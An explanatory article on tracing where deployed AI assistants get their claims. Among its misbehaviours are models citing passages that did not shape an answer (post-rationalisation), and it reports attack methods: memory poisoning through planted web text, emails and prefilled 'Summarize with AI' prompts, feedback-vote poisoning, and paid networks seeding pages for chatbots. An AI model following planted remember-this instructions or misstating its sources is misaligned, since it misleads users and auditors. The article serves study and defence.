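# Provenance tracking for what deployed AI systems learn from their users

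## What does a deployed system learn from its users, and what is a provenance record?

The provenance of a piece of information is where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. According to *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), this history helps people decide whether to trust the information, how to combine it with information from elsewhere, and whom to credit for it.

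AI assistants such as ChatGPT need this kind of history because they take in claims from their users. An assistant is built on a language model, whose weights (billions of numerical parameters) a developer sets by training on text. After release, the assistant still acquires information by searching documents and keeping notes on conversations, and its developer may retrain it on users' ratings. People call all of this learning, but only retraining changes the model. The model has to read the documents and notes again each time it uses them. Provenance tracking means recording where each claim came from and making that record available to users, the company that operates the system, or auditors.

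### Where a user's claim can end up

Suppose a clinic called Harbour Clinic takes walk-in patients, but an assistant tells a user that it no longer does. The assistant could have learned this false claim from a web page, a saved chat or upvotes, and how many people the claim misleads depends on which of these it came from.

In the web page case, someone has changed the clinic's entry in a community directory. When a user asks about the clinic, the assistant searches a collection of documents, copies the best-matching passages into the model's prompt (the text the model works from) and writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the directory's owner corrects the entry, answers improve once the search index is updated. Until then, the claim can reach everyone whose question brings up that page, including people who have never heard of the directory.

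In the saved chat, a user mentions that the clinic turned her away and no longer takes walk-ins. She may have misread a sign. The assistant writes a one-line note into its long-term memory, which outlasts the conversation, and loads it when she later asks where to go with a sprained wrist. In ChatGPT, such a memory belongs to one account, so the mistake mostly harms the person who made it. But even a private memory can hold other people's claims. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for memory, and a Gmail inbox can contain messages from anyone.

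Other systems pool what they learn from different users. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares systems including one that keeps a separate memory for each agent, one that keeps a separate memory for each user, and its own, which shares a memory across a whole organisation. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that sharing can cause when no user intends harm. In its leading example, a hospital employee asks an assistant to count last year's patients and explains that by "last year" she means the past twelve months. The assistant stores the exchange. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the assistant gives the count for the past twelve months without warning.

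Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such harmless conventions by hand. They paired each one with up to three related tasks that the assistant, running on GPT-4o, solved correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times. With the convention in the shared store, 57 to 71% of the later results changed, depending on the dataset. The tasks were chosen to be related to the conventions, so an ordinary office would see a lower rate over all its questions. A filter that rewrote each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the two hospital databases, where the store also held reusable program code.

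Recording who owns each entry can prevent a related failure, in which one user's entries appear in another user's session. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Mudgal and colleagues' experiments with synthetic users. Splitting the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after the search each blocked the leak.

Upvotes instead affect the assistant through feedback training, in which the developer updates the model's weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Suppose the assistant has already given the wrong answer to a few hundred people, and many of them, unable to check it, clicked the thumbs-up button. After training on those ratings, the new model may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about the clinic, even without a document or memory that contains it.

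A memory that only one account can read may also contribute to a model that other people use. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not use content from its business, enterprise and education workspaces for this purpose.

All of this can happen without bad intent, but it is also open to abuse. Memory poisoning means planting falsehoods in an assistant's memory, and feedback poisoning means giving dishonest ratings to shift its training.

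### The record, field by field

A provenance record is stored data about one item. It names the channel (the route by which the content reached the system), the contributor (the person, account or program that supplied it), the time of arrival and any earlier items from which the system derived this one. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed a detailed record for the memory of AI agents, meaning assistants that can also act through tools such as email or a payment service. Adapted to Harbour Clinic, with the channel and contributor spelled out, two records might look like this:

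| Field | Copy of the web page | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | doc-4410 | mem-0172 |
| Content | "Harbour Clinic no longer takes walk-in patients" | "Harbour Clinic no longer takes walk-in patients" |
| Channel | Web page | User's own message |
| Contributor | Directory account "quayside77" | Account holder, user 2093 |
| Writer | Outside website | The assistant |
| Time of arrival | 3 March 2026, 14:05 | 9 March 2026, 08:41 |
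| Derived from | No earlier item | Chat message msg-8831 |
| Trust level | External | Derived-trusted |
| Hash of the original | Hash of the page as fetched | Hash of the chat message |
| Signature | Key of the search tool | Key of the assistant |

A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Changing one character of the page changes its hash, so an auditor can check whether a stored copy is the one that arrived. The cryptographic signature covers all the other fields. Only the holder of a secret key could have made it, and any later edit to those fields invalidates it. Ouyang and Hou also store a hash of the prompt the model was given when it wrote the entry and, for each parent item, a weight that estimates how much that item influenced the new one.

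The user contributed the claim in the saved memory, but the assistant wrote the note, so the note carries the assistant's name and signature. Ouyang and Hou use a single writer field, which would name the assistant here. Without the derivation link (the pointer in the "derived from" row), the record would be accurate but nearly useless, because nothing else in it leads back to the woman who misread the sign.

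The trust level ranks an item by the channel it came through. Ouyang and Hou use four ranks: user prompts are trusted, arbitrary web content is external (the lowest rank), and items the model derives from others are derived-trusted or derived-untrusted, depending on their ancestry. The same false sentence therefore gets the second-highest rank when it comes from a user's message and the lowest when it comes from a web page. This is reasonable for security, because an attacker is more likely to write a web page than to type into the victim's account, but the rank is no help in judging whether a claim such as "the clinic takes walk-ins" is true.

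A source label does not show whether a statement is true. *TRACE* (2026), a design for managing the memory of several cooperating agents, links each statement to its source and, separately, to any later event that makes it obsolete. It does not count a check on the source as proof of the statement. In its example, a booking confirmation remains authentic and traceable after the customer has cancelled the booking. Similarly, Harbour Clinic might really have turned walk-in patients away for one week during building work. The record of that notice would have no errors, but an answer based on it a month later would still be wrong.

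An operator can record each upvote along with the account, the time, the answer the user rated and the version of the model that gave it. Training then blends that vote with many others into the weights, which contain no separate sentence about Harbour Clinic that anyone could attach a record to. The operator can then only estimate how particular votes contributed to the trained-in belief, for instance with influence functions, which approximate how a model would differ without a given training example.

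Signed records are also still rare in practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do. The descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it examined did not mention signatures or other protection against later tampering. Without such protection, anyone who reads a log has to trust whoever keeps it.

Operators decide separately whether to keep a record and whether to show it to anyone. ChatGPT may display a "Sources" list under a reply, with the past chat, saved memory, file or email that helped personalise it. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response, and omits the list when a user shares the conversation through a link. An operator could keep complete records and show them only to its security staff. A model can also write a citation in its answer that matches no stored record.

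### What was on file and what caused the answer

The table above shows documentary provenance, which is what the system stored about an item when it arrived. A user who has just gone to the wrong clinic wants to know what made the assistant give that answer. This is causal provenance, and a complete set of stored records does not establish it.

The W3C model describes the world in terms of entities (things, such as a web page or a saved note), activities (such as writing a summary) and agents (anyone or anything that bears responsibility for an activity). An activity can use some entities and generate others. Use is necessary for derivation but does not prove it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas; nobody would normally regard the painting as derived from that paint. Likewise, an assistant's log may show that the directory page was in the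 prompt even though the model produced the claim from its weights.

Wang and colleagues grade links by how they were established. The software around the model can log directly that it fetched a page or opened a memory. Finding out whether the page changed the answer requires inference from an experiment, such as removing the page and running the system again. The model's own account of its sources is the weakest evidence, because the model may cite a passage that played no part in the answer or omit a memory that shaped it. They also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it.

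The causal question has exact answers in databases, and researchers worked them out long before chatbots. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished where-provenance, the place from which a query copied a value, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced its presence in the result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel portal. A customer asks for the phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours, and the result includes BayTours, 415-1200. The number's where-provenance is the BayTours row in the table of agencies, from which it was copied. The number appears because BayTours runs boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. Either tour, together with the agency's row, would have been enough, and those two combinations are its why-provenance. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) notes that where-provenance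 is the one to ask for when a phone number is wrong, because it leads to the cell that needs correcting.

How-provenance adds the structure of the derivation. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, wrote it as a polynomial in which multiplication joins rows that the query used together and addition separates alternative derivations. In their example two results both draw on the same two rows, *r* and *s*, so a plain list of contributing rows cannot tell them apart. Their polynomials can:

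- first result: 2*s*² + *rs*
- second result: 2*r*² + *rs*

The first expression stands for three derivations, two that use row *s* twice and one that combines *r* with *s*. If *r* proves unreliable, we can set it to zero. The first expression then reduces to 2*s*², so *s* alone still supports that result. The second becomes zero, so its result has no remaining support.

The same notation applies to the clinic example. Let *d* be the directory page and *m* the saved memory. If the assistant would have given its wrong answer from either one alone, the provenance is *d* + *m*, and deleting only the page does not correct the answer. If it needed both, the provenance is *d* · *m*, and deleting either one corrects the answer. A database can compute such an expression because every step of a query is a defined operation on identifiable rows. A language model passes its whole prompt through its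 weights at once, and nobody can derive a polynomial from the result. An investigator can instead remove sources and see what changes, but removing them one at a time can be misleading. In the *d* + *m* case, the wrong answer remains after each separate removal, so the investigator may rule out both sources. Only removing them together reveals the cause, provided that the claim is not also in the weights.

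### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

Artificial intelligence had its own early version of source tracking. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described programs that attached a justification to each belief they held. The justification could be a set of other beliefs or the absence of a belief. For example, a program might assume that a clinic takes walk-ins as long as it has no notice to the contrary. When new information changed a belief, the system re-examined every belief that depended on it. When it found a contradiction, it followed the stored justifications back to the assumptions responsible. The system checked only whether its recorded reasons still held, not whether its beliefs were true.

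A derivation link contains less than one of Doyle's justifications, because it identifies the material behind a note but does not indicate whether that material is a good reason to believe it. A system could still use the link to trigger the same kind of review when a source disappears. Current products do not always do this. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it. A user who realises her mistake about Harbour Clinic and deletes the conversation may therefore have to find and delete the note as well.

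## How do people plant false beliefs in a system that learns from users?

Someone who wants to plant a false belief could target the documents an assistant searches, the memory it keeps or the ratings its developer trains on. Each target requires different access and leaves different traces for a provenance record to capture. The problem is older than today's assistants. In March 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages.

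Attempts to plant false beliefs are easier to document than their effects. An investigator can find a fake news site or a hidden instruction, but can't show that it changed an answer without knowing what the assistant would have said otherwise.

### Writing the pages an assistant will find

A person can plant a false document with little more than an account on a website that assistants cite. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put questions to ten services that search the web and list their sources, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and collected 17,211 citations. On the service whose citations were most concentrated, 71% went to 20 websites. The researchers then tested 22 publishing platforms linked to the cited sites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

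They also invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited those posts. The posts in their experiments contained made-up names, phrases and figures so that the researchers could recognise their own material in answers. This is good evidence that planted posts can affect answers, at least on a subject nobody else has written about. The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In matched tests, one article on a frequently cited platform had more impact than 20 posts on platforms cited less often, and a self-hosted blog had no effect for a week, even after 40 posts.

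Companies sell the planting of false beliefs as a service called generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about a fabricated research topic. Within an hour, one AI service cited a post and repeated its markers. They made only one purchase, so the result does not show how often such campaigns succeed.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger operation on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for accounts that promoted the same clients, and kept those that shared titles, served several clients or posted about a client at the same time as other accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

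The researchers then asked nine assistants the kinds of shopping questions that the network's articles target. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, even genuine coverage. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client, but Tang and colleagues treat this as an association, since an assistant might name a brand for other reasons. Stronger evidence came from Baidu's Wenxin assistant, which twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" when asked to rank road-bike brands. The "king" was a client the network had named in 1,185 articles, and 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

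A provenance record could store an article's address, date, account name and text without identifying the paying client. The network's accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, and each article looked ordinary on its own. Tang and colleagues found the network by comparing accounts, which requires more than the record of a single page.

The same problem arises in politics. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin in its answers about US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 responses, about half the total in NPR's test, and that one site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT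 linked to the Beacon, so a reader could see the immediate source, but NPR could not find out who ran it.

Publishing many articles does not guarantee that chatbots will repeat their claims. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. A month later, the audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those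 that flagged it as disinformation.

Nearly all of the 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The audit attributes them to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. Its sample was small, but a later test of claims that fact-checkers had already examined is consistent with this explanation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that in July 2026, six chatbots with web access debunked false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

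An attacker therefore has a better chance with an obscure subject than with a famous one. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a hot-dog-eating champion. Presumably nobody had written a page denying it. Harbour Clinic's walk-in policy is similarly obscure, since perhaps two or three pages on the web mention it.

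### Getting a note into someone else's memory

People other than the account holder can also write to an assistant's memory if the assistant reads their text on her behalf. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts like this, from 31 companies, in links that people had received by email. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

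These findings show only attempts, because Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or later acted on it. The company says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The buttons also expose a weakness in trust levels. The victim's click enters the planted text as a user's message, the channel that Ouyang and Hou's scheme ranks as most trusted. To detect this, the software would have to record that the prompt came from a link.

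In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who have no access to the account and can only place text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a file. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B, and measured how often the planted content ended up in memory.

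| Class of attack | What the planted text does | Saved by OpenClaw | Saved by Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 43% |
| Conditional command | Tells the agent to act once the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | 68% | 76% |
| Repetition | Repeats a claim so that it survives when the agent condenses a long session | 45% | 85% |
| Plain false fact | Presents a falsehood as useful information | 8% | 65% |
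| False precedent | Describes an earlier task that supposedly went well | 32% | 73% |
| Skill insertion | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58% |

On average, the agents saved the content in about 50% of cases. Dash and colleagues then opened a new session and asked a related question. Once saved, the planted entry influenced OpenClaw in 17% of cases and Hermes in 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

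The agents differ so much partly because Hermes saves information more freely. It also loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The rates could change with another model. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block, so they did not test the whole route the text would take in practice.

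Existing defences against prompt injection miss many of these attacks. Prompt injection means hiding commands in content that a model reads, and the defences look for such commands. Dash and colleagues tested four defences in MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that had a recognisable pattern, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that had none. PIGuard, a smaller detector, caught 52% and 18% respectively.

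In one example without a pattern, a network guide states that re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure. The sentence contains no command, and a genuine guide could include the same sentence with a different address. The researchers improved PIGuard by retraining it on memory poisoning, but it still caught only 47% of the attacks without a pattern. A detector that sees only the text has little evidence to use, because the honest and dishonest guides differ in who wrote them.

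For this reason, Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every entry when the agent saves it, so that the system can later give less weight to entries from untrusted sources. The record has to link the entry to the page it came from and preferably include a hash of that page, since the attacker can edit or delete the page later. The origin label also has to stay attached when the agent rewords the claim. If the label is lost or replaced with a more trusted one at that point, it is called provenance laundering.

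Attackers with more access need to plant very little. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes AgentPoison, an attack that requires direct write access to the collection an agent searches. It succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. An auditor who read 500 random entries from such a collection would have at most about a 39% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If each entry's record named its writer, the auditor could instead pull up everything a suspicious account had added.

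### Voting for a falsehood

Attackers can also plant false beliefs through feedback training, though it seems harder to abuse because users can only rate answers that the model has written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, upvotes the answer if it is false, downvotes it if it is true, and repeats this many times. The random choice matters because the attacker can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces, and the votes would have little left to change if the model always produced it.

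The researchers simulated such votes and mixed them with a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked the results on another model of the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main experiment, the false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about it:

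| Attacker's access | How often the model chose the falsehood |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompts and votes only | 51% |
| Prompts and votes only, with the target question added to each prompt | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack with direct access. After the attack with only prompts and votes, its score stayed around 60%. A developer who checked a new model only with standard benchmarks would probably not notice either attack.

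The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked what a wag was without offering two answers. An attacker with direct access to the data could still produce the falsehood 93% of the time. When the attacker had only prompts and votes, the model went back to its original answer, even when 40% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Most people ask open questions, so this seriously limits the attack as a way of spreading invented facts.

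The method worked better for behaviour the model could already produce. Hillel and colleagues used it to favour computer code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. They suggest that it is easier to make a model produce something more often when it can already produce it than to override what it has learned to introduce a new concept.

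Honest feedback from other users did little to dilute the attack. In an experiment with false financial news, again with two answers to choose from, the model picked the falsehood 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned votes all push in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other subjects and so do not cancel them. They cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples. If this holds for commercial feedback, an assistant with millions of mostly honest users could still be poisoned.

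It is unknown whether this holds for commercial models, which are far larger. Companies may also discard strange prompts, limit how much one account can contribute or combine users' votes with ratings from paid staff. Hillel and colleagues could not test such safeguards. When they tried the random-choice prompt on GPT-5, it produced the false statement 43% of the time, so the first step works on a much stronger model, but they did not train GPT-5 on the votes. The training method may also matter. They describe their results with DPO, a common alternative to their main method, as comparable, but the rates they report are far lower, at 11% with two answers to choose from and 5% for open questions.

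The simplest form of the attack would be easy to spot in a log that links each vote to an account, because one user would have sent a hundred or more similar prompts and rewarded the same claim each time. An attacker could hide this by varying the wording, which did not weaken the attack in the experiments, and by spreading the votes over Sybil accounts (many accounts that one person controls). After training, the log is the only direct evidence left, so removing account identifiers from the ratings to protect users' privacy also makes such attacks harder to trace.

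## Does a citation show what an answer rested on?

Many assistants put links beside the claims in their answers, and readers can follow a link to check whether the page contains the claim. Even if it does, the assistant may have got the claim from somewhere else, such as another page, a saved memory or the model's weights. Finding out where the claim came from requires an experiment on the model, which ordinary users can't run.

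### How links get into an answer

A model with a search tool either answers from its weights or runs a search, and models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. When a model searches, it writes one or more short queries, and the software around it adds passages from the results, usually numbered, to the prompt.

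Some systems add citations only after the answer is finished, by searching for pages that match each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls these citations unfaithful by design, because the search is unconnected to how the model produced the sentence. In other systems the model writes a bracketed number as part of the sentence, and the software turns it into a link. That number may reflect what the model used, but it isn't guaranteed to.

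The links can also leave out pages that an answer relied on. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations, with their search logs, from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found that some claims in the answers relied on pages that the search had returned but the assistant did not cite.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if it is correct, the model received the document, and the document causally influenced the statement.

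Suppose upvotes have already trained the false claim about Harbour Clinic into the model's weights. A user asks about walk-ins, the assistant retrieves the altered directory page, and the model writes that the clinic no longer takes them, with a link to the directory. The citation is correct even though the claim is false, because the claim does appear on the page. But if the model would have written the same sentence whatever the page contained, the citation is not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, where the model produces an answer from its weights and attaches a document that agrees with it.

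The difference matters to anyone who tries to fix the error. The directory's owner could correct the entry and still get the wrong answer from the assistant. An auditor who followed the link would investigate the directory account "quayside77" and overlook the voters, whose influence requires other methods to trace. The source lists that some assistants show for memories raise the same question of influence.

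### Changing the page and asking again

The most direct test of faithfulness is to alter the passage and repeat the question. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models, using 800 questions for each in their main experiment. Where a value, typically a date, appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and ran the model again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had taken it from the passages. If the answer still contained the original value, it had come from the model's weights, since the passages no longer contained it.

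Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the weights. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, with only 8 billion parameters.

The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% with a shift of two to five years, 8.2% with 18 to 40 years and 16.3% with 120 to 200 years. A model may follow a believable passage but rely on its weights when the passage is absurd. The percentages therefore depend partly on the test, and the rate with unaltered pages could differ.

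In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date from the passage and the date from its weights, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This was more helpful, because a reader who sees both dates knows there is something to check.

The presence of a citation did not help identify answers that came from a model's weights. In the four models with 3 billion or more parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers had a citation, about the same share as answers taken from the passages.

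Automatic checkers, which are models trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement, did not help either. They did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from its weights picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This explanation makes sense for ordinary use, but the altered passages in their experiment contradicted the original date, which a good checker should have noticed. The result also suggests that the checkers were poor at spotting a changed date.

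### Removing sources in random combinations

An investigator can also remove passages and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a method that gives every source a score:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Choose a random combination of sources to keep and remove the rest.
3. Give the model what remains and compute the probability *p* that it would write the original statement. Convert this to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
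4. Repeat with other combinations, then fit a formula that predicts the log odds by adding up a weight for each source that is present. The weights are the scores.

The fitting technique, LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant sources to zero. This keeps the number of repetitions low, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random combinations were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

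Suppose the assistant has retrieved three sources about Harbour Clinic: the directory page (*D*), a forum thread (*F*) and a map listing (*M*). It has written that the clinic no longer takes walk-ins. With invented numbers, the runs that keep the map listing might look like this:

| Sources kept | Probability of the same statement | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Directory, forum, map | 95.3% | 3 |
| Directory, map | 73.1% | 1 |
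| Forum, map | 26.9% | −1 |
| Map | 4.7% | −3 |

Removing the directory page lowers the log odds by 4, whether or not the forum thread is there. Removing the thread lowers them by 2. If the runs without the map listing give the same four values, the listing has no effect. Apart from a slight shrinkage that LASSO adds, the fitted formula is

log odds = −3 + 4*D* + 2*F* + 0*M*,

where each letter is 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is not. The directory page gets the highest score. The −3 means that with no sources at all, the model would still make the statement about 5% of the time.

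Removing random combinations of sources also helps when either of two sources would have been enough, a case where removing sources one at a time fails. Suppose the log odds are 3 when the directory page, the thread or both are present, and −3 when neither is. Some random combinations remove both, and a formula fitted to all the cases gives each source a weight of 3, which shows the investigator that both matter. The fit is imperfect because the formula adds the two weights even though either source is enough. With both present, it predicts log odds of 4.5 instead of 3.

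Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that when a prompt injection had changed the answer, the method gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. An operator could use the method to investigate a suspicious answer, but would have to run the model a few dozen more times.

Detecting answers that came from the weights is harder. In principle, every source should score close to zero for these answers. Abbas and colleagues tested the simpler one-at-a-time version, which scored only 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One likely reason is that a passage can make an answer more probable even when the model would have given that answer without it. The best approach compared the probability of the disputed date with and without the retrieved text. It averaged 0.79, which Abbas and colleagues consider too inaccurate to act on.

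### Moving a citation with four words

Other experiments leave the cited passage unchanged and try to get the model to cite a different one. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, added them to other documents, and repeated the questions. In cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was a relevant document that the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

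Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that does not mention Ledger. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

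The control ran the same prompt without the planted words. In the main version of the test, this restored the original prompt and answer, so the control rate was zero. The control mattered much more in another version, where the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them, so the planted words don't explain the high rate.

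Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The agents had practised searching and answering, and were rewarded when their final answer matched a reference. All four models received the same five passages per question, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the percentage of cited claims for which the citation moved to the planted passage.

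| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results by saying that roughly one in seven of the original model's citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. This fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but on QAMPARI the rate was about one in eleven. None of the agents was measurably better than the model it came from. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was three percentage points worse. The experiment was large enough to detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

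This is to be expected, because the reward never depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used. But the researchers turned off the agents' own searching to keep the comparison fair, and the training might have more effect when agents choose their own sources.

The one-in-seven figure also measures how easily citations move, which is slightly different from how many are unfaithful in normal use. The citation to the article on Ledger may have been faithful until the researchers edited the other passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a further objection, that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

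*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why a few matching words can have this effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

In one example, Van Dort and Heuss ask a model for the capital of Uganda. If the document also mentions Uganda, early layers mark the name where it appears in the question, and later layers use this mark when producing a citation. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the signals at the answer word should matter a great deal, but they were not among the most decisive. The researchers also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20%, with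 almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

These findings suggest that the model produces citations partly by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Van Dort and Heuss studied only one fairly small model, mainly with a single document in the prompt, and did not trace how the model arrives at its answer. If larger assistants work similarly, they could cite a page largely because it names Harbour Clinic, whether or not the claim came from that page.

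### How well deployed assistants cite

Outsiders usually cannot edit the passages a commercial assistant retrieves, so large audits test correctness by checking whether the cited pages support the answer.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one such audit with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Some links led to pages that did not contain the claim, and others to pages that did not exist. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which look like thorough research but do not support the text.

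The answers date from May and June 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. This may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use, because Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source without linking to it.

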